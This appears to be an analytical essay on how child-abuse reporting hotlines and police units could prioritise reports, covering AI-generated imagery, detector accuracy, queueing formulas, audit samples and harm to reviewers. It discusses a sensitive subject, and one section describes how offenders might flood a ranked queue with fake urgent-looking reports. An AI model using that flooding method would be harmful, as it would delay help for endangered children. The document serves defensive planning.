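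That calculation is only an illustration. Wolfe's participants had to find a small object in a cluttered picture, whereas abuse is often obvious as soon as someone opens the file. The comparison is better for a long video with a few abusive seconds, or a chat log in which one message out of thousands shows that a child is in danger. Deciding whether a person in a picture is 17 or 22 carries a different risk. The reviewer sees the person at once, but a reviewer who expects an adult may judge a doubtful case to be one.

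The timescales also differ. A ten-minute delay can kill a patient, but it makes no difference to most abuse reports, which may wait for days or weeks. Officers could in principle take more care than nurses can, and return to a report they were unsure about. But a monitor usually sounds again if the patient gets worse, as the San Francisco monitors did before every arrest. If an officer closes a report about an abused child, there may never be another.

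Hotlines also differ from hospitals in that an offender might flood them deliberately. Someone could upload newly generated images in bulk from disposable or hacked accounts to delay the review of other reports. This danger is still hypothetical for hotlines, and the offender would run some risk because every upload can leave evidence. But flooding would exploit the shortage of time, the best established of the three mechanisms, and hiring more reviewers would be a poor defense because an offender could upload files faster than a hotline could expand its staff.

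Ndichu and colleagues warn that security analysts under pressure suppress alerts with blanket rules, which create blind spots that skilled attackers can use. Similarly, if a hotline suppressed everything that arrived in bulk, offenders would have a reason to hide real material in mass uploads.

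## Whether generated material can safely wait

A rule that delays only generated images would be less crude than one that suppresses everything arriving in bulk. It would aim to help investigators reach children in present danger sooner. *OpenAI wants to stop deepfakes from overwhelming child abuse tiplines* (gen-ai.news, 2026) presents this as a benefit of OpenAI's new image classifier. NCMEC calls labels for generated content "critical to law enforcement's triage and investigation of reports".

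### The case for making generated images wait

The proposal makes the most sense for victim identification, which means finding out who the child in a picture is. Analysts look for clues such as a school uniform or the view from a window. If software invented the child, the search will fail, and the analysts may never find out why, because a failed search for a real child looks the same.

Suppose a team has 500 hours, each search takes ten, and 100 new images are waiting, 30 of which show invented children. If the team can't tell which children are invented, about 15 of its 50 searches will be for children who don't exist. If every image were correctly labeled as showing a real or an invented child, the team would search for 50 real children instead of about 35. If 80 of the images showed invented children, the team would search for only about ten of the 20 real children without labels, but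 with them it could search for all 20 and have 300 hours left.

The benefit therefore grows with the number of generated images, which has no natural limit because a computer can produce new ones without a child being photographed. The IWF's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) lists "operational harm" alongside harm to children among the harms of generated material.

For now, the benefit is probably modest, since only about 1% of the criminal images the IWF recorded in 2025 were AI-generated. But many of the others are old pictures of children whom police have already identified, so the generated share is probably higher among the images that require a search.

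### Real children in generated images

Generated material often involves a child in danger, although the case for waiting assumes otherwise. NCMEC counts more than 275 identified direct victims of generated CSAM for 2024 and 2025. In many of these cases, the offender knew the child and had direct access to them. Someone who makes sexual images of a child they look after may also be abusing that child, or may start to, and the generated image could be the only warning police get. British police already treat access to children as one of the main signs of risk when they rank suspects.

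Offenders also alter recordings of real abuse. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that they often train models on pictures of real victims, and that IWF analysts often see new images of well-known victims. Police may have found those children years ago, so nobody has to search for them again, although the new images still harm them. The danger is greater when police don't know of the original recording, because the altered version may be their only trace of a child nobody has found, and delaying its review would delay the search.

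A child who is being blackmailed with a generated picture may need help within hours. NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send a nude picture, so the offender generated one and used it to demand more explicit images. The threat works as long as the child believes that friends or parents might think the picture is real.

Other fakes come from classmates, and these cases also involve an identifiable child. The school and the child's parents can often do more than a detective, but only if someone reads the report soon enough to tell them.

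### What the counts leave out

The 275 victims show that some generated images lead police to real children, but not how often. Assuming one child per successful report, if police investigated 1,000 reports, more than a quarter led to a child, and generated material should go near the front of the queue. If they investigated 100,000, fewer than three in a thousand did. NCMEC's page on generative AI doesn't give the number of investigations or the success rate for ordinary photographs, so we can't tell whether generated images are less likely to lead to a child.

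"Many" is also vague. We don't know how many of the offenders had access to the child, and cases in which they did may be overrepresented because they are easier to solve. A detective who finds altered pictures of a suspect's stepdaughter can quickly learn her name, whereas a child whose photograph a stranger copied from social media may remain unidentified. Some victims may also have gone to the police themselves, so faster review of reports would not have helped them. But the count leaves out every victim whom nobody has identified, so the true number is higher.

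The IWF has better data on children who report images of themselves through Report Remove, the British service for under-18s. The IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online ‘sextortion’* (2026) gives 1,894 reports for 2025, so the 397 suspected fakes that year made up 21%. The charity Safeline quotes the same share.

The 420 suspected fakes in the first half of 2026 are harder to interpret without the total number of reports for those six months. If reports continued at the 2025 rate, the share of suspected fakes more than doubled, to 44%. If the total grew by 66% again, as it did in 2025, the share rose only to about 27%. Either increase would matter, but the first would mean that fakes were quickly becoming the typical case.

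The figures also cover more than AI images. The IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* describes the pictures as suspected AI or "otherwise manipulated", and a child may not know how a picture was made. ESCB, a British child-safeguarding board, reports that 268 of the cases the IWF had acted on by the end of June 2026 involved suspected fakes and confirmed CSAM. If all 268 came from the 420 reports from that half-year, the IWF confirmed 64% of those reports. It confirmed 62% of all Report Remove reports in 2025, so suspected fakes seem about as likely as other pictures to be illegal.

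Report Remove can't show what share of generated images depict real children, because only real children use the service. To estimate that share, a hotline would have to take a random sample of generated files from its ordinary reports and investigate where each came from.

### Telling generated images from photographs

Even if generated images could wait, a hotline would first have to recognize them. OpenAI's classifier is the first widely available one with a specific signal for AI-generated CSAM, but Newsroom America's summary of the announcement gives no accuracy figure for that signal. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of flags, but this figure doesn't show how many of the confirmed images were generated or whether the signal correctly identified them.

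A hotline would need to know how often the signal misses generated images and how often it marks a photograph as generated, both overall and for different groups of children. Rodriguez and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI's own figures show a large racial gap in the classifier's main signal. The AI signal may not have the same gap, but an average error rate could hide one. If the signal more often mistook photographs of Black children for generated images, those children would wait longest under the proposed rule.

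Independent tests of other detectors are discouraging. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, published in March 2025, Chandra and colleagues tested detectors on 1,975 images, along with video and audio, collected from social media and from users of a detection service. The best open-source image detectors scored 45% lower on AUROC than on older test sets. A drop that large from a perfect score of 1 would leave a detector at 0.55, barely better than guessing. Commercial detectors did better but didn't match human forensic analysts.

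Ordinary people also do little better than guessing. In a Microsoft experiment, also published in 2025, more than 12,500 people judged whether pictures were real or generated and were right 62% of the time. NCMEC's analysts have far more practice and may recognize a known victim or series, so they probably do better. Neither study used abuse images, and both generators and detectors have changed since. The drop in the first study should still concern hotlines, because offenders don't limit themselves to the generators a detector was trained on.

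A correct detector result can also mislead a reviewer. If someone alters a photograph of a real child, a detector may correctly label the image as generated, and the reviewer may wrongly conclude that no real child is involved. A better detector wouldn't prevent that mistake.

Provenance marks remove some guesswork because the tool that makes a picture also records its origin. Runway, which makes image and video generators, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it adds marks that follow C2PA, an industry standard for attaching a signed record to a file. It calls such marks useful but not a complete solution. A screenshot loses the record, and someone who runs an open-source generator at home can leave it out, so a missing mark is almost no evidence that a picture is a photograph. A valid mark is good evidence that a particular tool produced the file, though the tool may have started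 from a photograph of a real child.

The company that runs an image generator often has better evidence of how a picture was made than a detector could provide, because it may still have the user's prompt, any photograph the user uploaded and the finished image. These records can show whether the user altered a real child's photograph or described an invented child. In its developer guide, OpenAI asks developers to attach a stable identifier for each user to requests to generate or edit images, which makes it easier to trace a picture to an account. Companies have no such records for pictures that offenders make on their own computers.

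Companies label few of the generated files they report. NCMEC staff categorized more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated from 2023 to 2025, while companies labeled just over 11,000, although the reporting form has had an option to do so since October 2023. Even if every company label matched one of NCMEC's, companies labeled only about 7% of the files that NCMEC did.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to companies. A social network that finds a picture in a user's account can't look up how someone made it, and NCMEC's page gives no error rate for its own staff. But the comparison shows that police can't assume an unlabeled file is a photograph. If they sorted by company labels alone, nearly all the generated files would remain in the queue they were trying to shorten.

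### Comparing the two errors

If generated images wait and a detector labels a real photograph as generated, nobody looks for the child, and the abuse may continue. If it labels a generated image as real, analysts spend hours on a search that can't succeed. The first error is usually much worse, but in an overloaded team the second can also harm a child, because it takes hours away from another search.

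How often each error happens depends on how common generated images are. Suppose a detector marks 90% of generated images correctly but also marks 5% of photographs as generated. For 10,000 new images, the results would be:

| Generated images among the 10,000 | Correctly marked as generated | Photographs wrongly marked | Photographs as a share of all marked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 495 | 85% |
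| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 450 | 33% |
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,500 | 250 | 5% |

If 1% of the images were generated, as in the IWF's 2025 figures, most of the images set aside would be photographs of real children. The team would avoid 90 fruitless searches but postpone 495 that might have succeeded. The detector becomes more useful as generated images become more common, but even if they made up half of the total, 250 photographs of real children would be set aside.

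A hotline could demand more certainty before setting an image aside. If failing to search for a real child is as bad as 50 fruitless searches, an image should wait only when the chance that it is a photograph is below one in 51, or about 2%. Even the last row of the table does not meet that standard. The figure of 50 is an assumption, and people who think a missed child is worse would want a lower threshold.

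A detector that performed well before the rule might also make more errors once the rule became known. Offenders who learned that police postpone generated images would have a reason to make recordings of real abuse look generated.

### How the law treats generated images

The law doesn't let hotlines or police simply disregard generated images. Under US federal law, child pornography includes computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from pictures of a real minor in sexually explicit conduct, and pictures altered to show an identifiable minor in such conduct. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down an earlier ban that also covered images only appearing to show a minor, partly because making them needn't involve a child. Congress adopted narrower wording in 2003.

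A separate US obscenity law applies even if the child doesn't exist, but courts may limit its use against people who possess such images privately at home. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of privately possessing obscene generated images but allowed charges of producing and distributing them to continue. The government appealed. An image of an invented child can therefore be harder to prosecute than an altered photograph of a real one.

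British law distinguishes less between real and generated images. Since 1994 it has covered "pseudo-photographs", images that look like photographs however they were made, and a later law covers drawings and other non-photographic images. According to Safeline, the government announced in February 2025 a further offense of making, possessing or supplying a tool designed to generate child abuse images.

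These rules determine what is illegal, but they don't determine which reports are urgent. A prosecutor may have good reason to care whether the child in a picture exists, but a stranger who blackmails a child with a fake picture is dangerous whichever law applies to it.

### Better grounds for priority

"Generated" describes how someone made a picture, while a report's priority should depend on whether a child needs protection. Let *s* be the chance that an image is generated, *a* the chance that a report leads to a child in danger if the image is a photograph, and *g* the same chance if it is generated. The overall chance is

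(1 − *s*)*a* + *sg*.

The 275 identified victims show that *g* is above zero, but the case for waiting treats it as zero. If *a* were 2% and *g* were 1%, an image that was 90% likely to be generated would still have a 1.1% chance of leading to a child in danger. The label would cut the report's value by a little under half. A message showing that the user was talking to a child could raise its value many times over.

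These invented reports show how badly the label can order a queue:

| Report | Image | Identifiable child | Contact or access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coach has altered a photograph of a player | Generated | Yes | Sees the child every week |
| A stranger threatens to send a fake picture to a child's friends | Generated | Yes | In contact now |
| A user uploads a photograph that is on no hash list | Photograph | Not yet | Unknown, but whoever took it was with the child |
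| A user shares a picture that has circulated for 20 years | Photograph | Police found the child long ago | None known |
| A user asks an image generator for pictures of an invented child | Generated | No | None known |

A rule that delayed reports of generated images would put the 20-year-old picture ahead of the coach and the blackmailer. If police instead looked for an identifiable child, access to a child, contact with a child and new material, they would start with the first three reports.

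Whether an image is generated matters most when the material is new. A new photograph means someone was recently with a child or an older recording has just surfaced, while a new generated image may mean only that someone typed a request. So it makes sense to give novelty less weight when an image is probably generated, as long as the other three facts keep their full weight.

The fifth report could reasonably wait. The generator's records show that the user described an invented child and uploaded no photograph, and nothing suggests contact with a real child. Police should still check the user's name first, since the same person might work at a school or appear in another platform's report. Reports like this are a much smaller group than "generated images", but they are the part of the original proposal that seems safe.

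For everything else, the label is more useful for deciding how to investigate than when. In an altered photograph, the face may be real and the room invented, so searching for the room would waste analysts' time, while searching for the original photograph could lead them to the child. Analysts therefore need to know whether the software invented the child or altered a real picture. Until someone can tell, it is safer to assume that the child is real.

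## How to divide scarce human review

Whether an image is generated is only one factor in deciding which report to open next. Reviewers also have to compare a long chat log with a single picture, or a probable case with an urgent one. They can do so by estimating the chance that each report is a true case (here, one that leads to a child in danger), the harm that reviewing it could prevent, and the time the review would take.

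### The value of a minute

Let *p* be the chance that a report is a true case, *B* the harm that review would prevent if it is, and *m* the minutes the review takes. On average, each minute of review then prevents harm of

*pB* / *m*.

Reviewers should start with the report that has the highest *pB*/*m* and work down. Suppose an officer has one hour left and can review either one report that takes the whole hour and has a *pB* of 12, or six reports that take ten minutes each and have a *pB* of 3 each. Reviewing the six short reports would prevent 18 units of harm, compared with 12 for the long one. Whenever an officer spends time on a report with a lower *pB*/*m* while one with a higher ratio waits, swapping them would prevent more harm.

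*B* differs from the seriousness of the abuse. Reviewing a report that is certainly true and concerns terrible crimes may still prevent very little if the offender is already in prison and the child is safe.

The best evidence that this distinction matters comes from American child protection, where social workers decide which reported families to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial (N = 4,681) in which teams could see a software score for some families. The score, from 1 to 20, predicted whether the authorities would place a child in foster care within two years. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families in both groups.

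The teams did not simply investigate more of the high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills suggest that the workers also considered how much another visit would help, for instance because something in the family had recently changed. They infer this partly from the teams' discussion notes, and the referrals concerned abuse and neglect in general, not online material. But the trial measured what happened to children, which none of the studies of ranked security alerts could do.

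Meta already ranks posts for human review in a similar way. According to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), its system gives the next available reviewer the post with the highest value, based on the post's predicted views, its predicted severity and the time a review takes. Views are a reasonable measure of harm when a post does damage by spreading, but they would mislead a hotline, because a picture that almost nobody has seen may come from ongoing abuse.

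Review time is the least studied of the three estimates, and Uetz and colleagues knew of no accepted model for predicting it. A hotline could start with its own average review times for memes, single images, long videos and chat logs.

### Urgency

Some reports lose their value while they wait. Suppose reviewing a blackmail report would prevent 10 units of harm if done today but none if done tomorrow, while reviewing a report of continuing abuse would prevent 12 today or 11 tomorrow. An officer who can review one report a day should take the blackmail report first, because that order prevents 21 units of harm in total and the reverse prevents 12.

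The general rule follows from comparing two neighbors in the queue. Let *d* be the harm that each minute of delay adds if a case is true. Reviewing report 1 first makes report 2 wait *m*₁ minutes, at an expected cost of *p*₂*d*₂*m*₁. The opposite order costs *p*₁*d*₁*m*₂. Report 1 should therefore go first if

*p*₁*d*₁ / *m*₁ > *p*₂*d*₂ / *m*₂.

Queueing theorists call this the *cμ* rule, where *c* is the loss from waiting and *μ* is the speed of service. A hotline needs *pB*/*m* to help decide which reports to review and *pd*/*m* to help put them in order.

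The harm from delay can also change over time. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) develops a scheduling rule for harmful posts when nobody knows how many views they will get. An abuse report's place in the queue likewise needs recalculating when police learn something new about the suspect.

Software that sorts reports by urgency will put some in the wrong group, and the rule has to allow for that. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) does this by averaging the harm from delay over the cases that each predicted group actually contains. Suppose a day's delay causes 1 unit of harm for a routine report and 100 for an urgent one, and 5% of the reports that software labels routine are urgent. A day's delay to a report labeled routine then causes an average harm of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100, or about 6 units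 instead of 1.

Lee and colleagues proved that their corrected rule is close to optimal for a very busy queue. They also tested it on a simulated moderation queue built from real online comments, where it beat the best of 672 versions of a machine-learning scheduler. A hotline would need to know its software's error rates to use the rule.

### How waits grow near capacity

Long queues can form even when reviewers have enough time for everything that arrives. Reports come in unevenly, and a reviewer can't save the idle minutes of a quiet hour for a busy one. In the simplest model, one reviewer handles reports that arrive at random, and review times vary randomly around an average of *m* minutes. If arriving reports take up a share *ρ* of the reviewer's time, the average wait before review is

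*mρ* / (1 − *ρ*).

For reviews that take ten minutes on average, the formula gives these waits:

| Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 40 minutes |
| 90% | 90 minutes |
| 95% | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| 99% | 16 hours 30 minutes |

When a unit goes from using 90% of its review capacity to using 99%, the number of reports has risen by a tenth, but the wait has become eleven times as long. A modest increase in reports can therefore cause a sudden crisis in a unit that had been coping. At 100% or more, the queue grows without limit.

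Reviewing urgent reports first shortens their wait but lengthens it for the rest. Suppose a reviewer is busy 95% of the time and a fifth of the reports are urgent. If the urgent reports go first, they wait about 12 minutes instead of 190, while the rest wait about 235. The average over all reports stays at 190 minutes if reviews take equally long in both groups.

The added delay may fall on people who also need help quickly. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) modeled hospital queues in which software moves suspicious brain scans to the front. Patients with the conditions the software looked for waited less, but patients with other urgent conditions could wait substantially longer. Similarly, if a hotline has a good image classifier but nothing comparable for text, a child whose case consists of a chat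 log could wait longer for help.

Faster reviews shorten the wait for all reports. If the reviewer in the model needed nine minutes per report instead of ten, the average wait would fall from 190 minutes to about 53. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily the effects of speed and ranking can be confused. Eight radiologists at a Singapore hospital read 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival and later read the same ones in an order set by software, which also drafted the reports. The average turnaround fell from 711 minutes to 42 for critical X-rays, but it also fell from 826 to 88 for normal ones, which ranking alone would have delayed. The drafts had cut the typical time per report from two minutes to about half a minute.

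### An example with 10,000 reports a day

Many police units receive far more reports than they can review, so they have to decide which ones to leave unread. Suppose a unit receives 10,000 reports a day and can review 1,000, and software sorts the reports into three groups. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that reviewers recognize every true case they open.

| Group | Reports | Share that are true cases | True cases |
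|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| B | 3,000 | 2% | 60 |
| C | 6,000 | 0.1% | 6 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1.7% | 166 |

If officers work in order of arrival, they review a tenth of each group and find about 17 true cases, compared with 100 if they review group A. Now suppose 10,000 more reports arrive each day, of which five (0.05%) are true.

| Situation | True cases | Found in order of arrival | Found by ranking |
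|---|---|---|---|
| Original 10,000 reports | 166 | 17 | 100 |
| 10,000 more, all with low scores | 171 | 9 | 100 |
| 10,000 more, 500 of them worthless but scored as group A | 171 | 9 | 67 |

Doubling the volume nearly halves what officers find when they review reports in order of arrival, but it doesn't reduce finds from a ranked queue as long as the new reports score low. Adding just 500 worthless reports that look like group A reduces the unit's finds by a third. A unit that ranks its reports should therefore worry less about the total volume than about the number of bad reports that resemble good ones.

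The best order also depends on how long each review takes. Suppose officers have 250 hours a day, enough for 1,000 reviews at 15 minutes each. If reports in group A take 30 minutes and those in group B take five, officers find 0.2 true cases per hour in group A and 0.24 in group B. They should review group B first, although its reports are only a fifth as likely to be true. In 250 hours, they could review all of group B and find 60 cases, or half of group A and find 50.

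This assumes that finding a case prevents the same amount of harm in both groups. If finding a case in group A prevented more than 1.2 times as much harm as finding one in group B, group A would come first again. Because this difference is so small, a unit would need better estimates of harm and review time before reorganizing its work.

### Merging duplicates and returning incomplete reports

A hotline should combine reports about the same person and ask for missing details before it ranks anything. Merging saves a second review and brings together facts that may change the priority score. Grossman and colleagues give the example of two reports from different platforms about users called bobthecat3 and bobthecat4. Reports about sextortion gangs are harder to link by account details because the gangs discard email addresses and phone numbers after one use. But they reuse whole sentences in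 their chats, so software could link the reports by wording.

NCMEC has begun to link reports with similar identifiers, but not for every kind of identifier. Even when NCMEC links reports, an officer may not see the link, because police agencies use many different programs to read them. The evidence for merging reports comes from interviews, and nobody has published a measurement of how much time better merging would save.

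The evidence for returning incomplete reports is also indirect. Grindr and X.AI resent reports with more information, so platforms can sometimes supply what was missing, but no study has tested an automatic request for missing fields. Since NCMEC can't safely dictate what American platforms report, Grossman and colleagues recommend that another organization publish a guide to the essential fields.

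A returned report should keep its place in the queue while the platform looks for the missing address. Otherwise, a company's mistake could delay help for a child by days.

### Reserving time for urgent and low-ranked reports

The queue formula suggests keeping some reviewers deliberately underused so that they can open urgent reports almost at once. NCMEC escalated about 145 reports a day in 2025. If a first look at each took ten minutes, the work would keep one reviewer busy around the clock. With two reviewers always on duty, each would be busy about half the time, and reports would wait about three minutes on average. This is a calculation, and no published trial has tested such a team at a hotline.

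Reserving time for the bottom of the queue protects against a different danger, that software gives a true case a low score and nobody ever sees it. The most relevant evidence is a computer simulation of a Hamburg hospital by Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*. They compared several ways of ordering about a million simulated chest X-rays. These are the results for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung:

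| Method | Average time to report | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80 minutes | 890 minutes |
| Ranking by software | 36 minutes | 1,178 minutes |
| Ranking, with a limit on waiting time | 39 minutes | 979 minutes |

Ranking X-rays by urgency more than halved the average wait, but a few patients waited longer than before because the software had missed their condition. Moving any X-ray to the front after a maximum wait removed most of that extra delay and lengthened the average wait by only three minutes. Baltruschat and colleagues also tested a more sensitive setting that missed fewer cases, but it increased the longest wait to 1,293 minutes because it marked many more harmless X-rays as urgent.

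A waiting limit works in a hospital that clears its list every day, as the simulated one did. It would fail in the unit with 10,000 reports and 1,000 reviews. If every report moved to the front after a week, 9,000 reports a day would soon move up for only 1,000 reviews, and officers would again work in order of arrival. An overloaded unit should instead reserve a fixed number of reviews for randomly chosen low-ranked reports.

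### Audit samples

Random reviews also let the unit estimate how many cases it misses. Suppose it moves 50 of its 1,000 daily reviews from group A to an audit sample, a random selection of the reports it would otherwise close unread. It then finds about five fewer cases a day in group A and about one more every three days in the sample. The unit accepts this large loss to learn whether its ranking works.

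Finding no true cases in a small sample is weak evidence that few are being missed. After six days, the unit has audited 300 reports. If a share *x* of the closed reports were true cases, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *x*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *x* is about 1%. So a unit that finds none can't rule out a rate near 1%, which would mean 90 missed cases among the 9,000 reports closed each day. In the example, groups B and C contain 66 true cases a day, and the unit would have an 11% chance of finding none in its first 300 audits.

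An overall rate can hide a much worse one in a smaller group, as with the classifier that missed far more abusive images of Black children. If a group makes up 5% of the closed reports, a sample of 300 will include only about 15 from it. Finding no true cases among those 15 is compatible with a rate as high as 18% in that group. To get the same precision for every group, the unit would have to audit about 300 reports from each. Useful ways to group the reports include sending platform, report type and the child's apparent background.

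The estimates depend on accurate reviews, and a quick look at 300 closed reports could miss cases that a full investigation would find. To catch such misses, the unit could fully investigate a few of the reports and later check whether the subjects of the others were arrested. Auditors who see almost nothing but harmless reports may also overlook an obvious case, and supervisors can test for that by mixing in reports with known outcomes.

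There seems to be no published audit of closed abuse reports. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* comes closest, proposing that reviewers spend part of their time labeling posts the software is unsure about. That would improve the software, but only a random sample would give an unbiased estimate of what it misses.

### Feeding outcomes back

*p* is meant to predict whether a report will lead to a child in danger, so a hotline can improve its ranking only if police tell it the outcomes. The random sample adds outcomes for reports that the unit would otherwise have closed unread.

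Feedback can also push a ranking too far in one direction. Freitas and colleagues designed a way for security analysts to vote a type of evidence up or down. Six votes in the same direction double or halve its weight, and further votes have no effect. The limit prevents a few annoyed analysts from hiding a whole category of incidents. Microsoft has tested the feature but not switched it on for customers, so there are no results from real use.

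Learning how a case ended may also benefit officers. Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues (2023), in *The mental health of officials who regularly examine child sexual abuse material*, surveyed 500 American investigators, forensic examiners and others who had seen such material at work. Only 30% always learned how their cases ended. The more often respondents learned the outcome, the fewer symptoms of depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress they had. The survey can't show that learning outcomes caused the difference, but sharing them takes little effort.

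### Deliberate flooding

The example also shows how an offender might flood a hotline to hide real abuse. Reviewers working through a ranked queue reach low-scoring junk last, so a capable attacker would send fake reports that look most urgent, like the 500 worthless ones that scored as group A.

One defense is to limit the review time spent on any cluster of similar reports. Suppose the unit notices that the 500 reports share the same accounts or image style and gives them 100 of its 1,000 reviews. With the other 900, it finds 90 true cases in group A instead of 67. But if the offender has hidden one real file among the 500, the unit has only a 20% chance of opening it that day. Officers should choose the 100 at random, so that nobody can predict which files will go unopened, and keep the rest for later comparison with other reports.

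Someone could distort the ranking itself by flooding the system with one kind of evidence. Microsoft's system gives more weight to rare kinds of evidence, so a flood could make that kind look common and push real incidents down the queue. To counter this, Freitas and colleagues combine several kinds of evidence, watch for sudden changes in how often each appears, and return to an earlier version of the model if necessary. They report no test of these measures against an attack.

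Junk reports can also displace other reports in the audit sample. If 10,000 junk reports were added to the 9,000 reports that the unit already closes each day, more than half of a simple random sample would be junk. Sampling the suspicious cluster separately would keep the estimate for the other reports as precise as before.

### Harm to reviewers

Looking at abuse can harm the person who reviews it, and *pB*/*m* leaves this out. If *w* is the expected harm to the reviewer, the value of a minute becomes

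(*pB* − *w*) / *m*.

Nobody knows how to put *w* and *B* on one scale, but the formula still implies that when *pB* is close to zero, as with an old video that police have already identified, a person shouldn't watch the file again just because there is time. Merging duplicates helps because it prevents these repeat viewings. If a platform leaves a file unopened, a detective may have to view it instead, so a hotline should count viewings by everyone who handles a report.

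Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, surveyed 166 content moderators abroad and 19 in the United States. In both groups, about 26% scored above the threshold for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and between 42% and 49% scored above the threshold for depression. Questionnaires may overstate the rate of illness. Clinicians who interviewed the 19 U.S. moderators diagnosed current PTSD in one, although five had scored above the questionnaire's threshold. They also found a current mood disorder in three of the 19, compared with none of 26 technology workers who didn't moderate content. Neither survey measured the moderators' health before they took the job.

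Researchers disagree about whether viewing more disturbing material does more harm. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, studied 160 moderators at one company and found more distress among those who saw disturbing content daily than among those who saw it less often. Mitchell and colleagues found almost no link between how much investigators viewed and their mental health, except that those who often saw violent material had more post-traumatic symptoms. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear effect of daily hours either, but most of their moderators viewed distressing content for four hours a day or less, so the study can't show what eight hours would do.

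The investigators' result may also understate the harm, because people who couldn't bear the work had already left, so it isn't good evidence that exposure is harmless. A daily limit on viewing is a reasonable precaution, and the staffing plan has to account for it. If nobody viewed material for more than four hours a day, the 250 hours of review in the example would need 63 people instead of 32.

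The evidence for other protections is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues found better mental health among investigators who had more control over their assignments or whose agency had a wellness program. Gauthier and colleagues linked poor workplace culture to more severe depression among moderators. These are correlations, and people in good mental health may find it easier to gain control over their work or think well of their employer.

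Blurring images or removing their color has been more disappointing in experiments. In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 309 people to view original, blurred or gray versions of disturbing pictures. Mood and anxiety worsened about equally in all three groups. In a second study, 365 people chose which version to view, and those who chose blurred or gray pictures fared no better.

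Few of the participants had worked as moderators, the session lasted about half an hour, and the pictures showed things like injuries and cruelty to animals, not child abuse. In an earlier study, working moderators felt more positive after two weeks of viewing images in gray, while blurred images frustrated them and made them feel less positive. Hotlines can reasonably offer these tools to reviewers who want them, but shouldn't assign anyone more material on the assumption that the tools make it safe.
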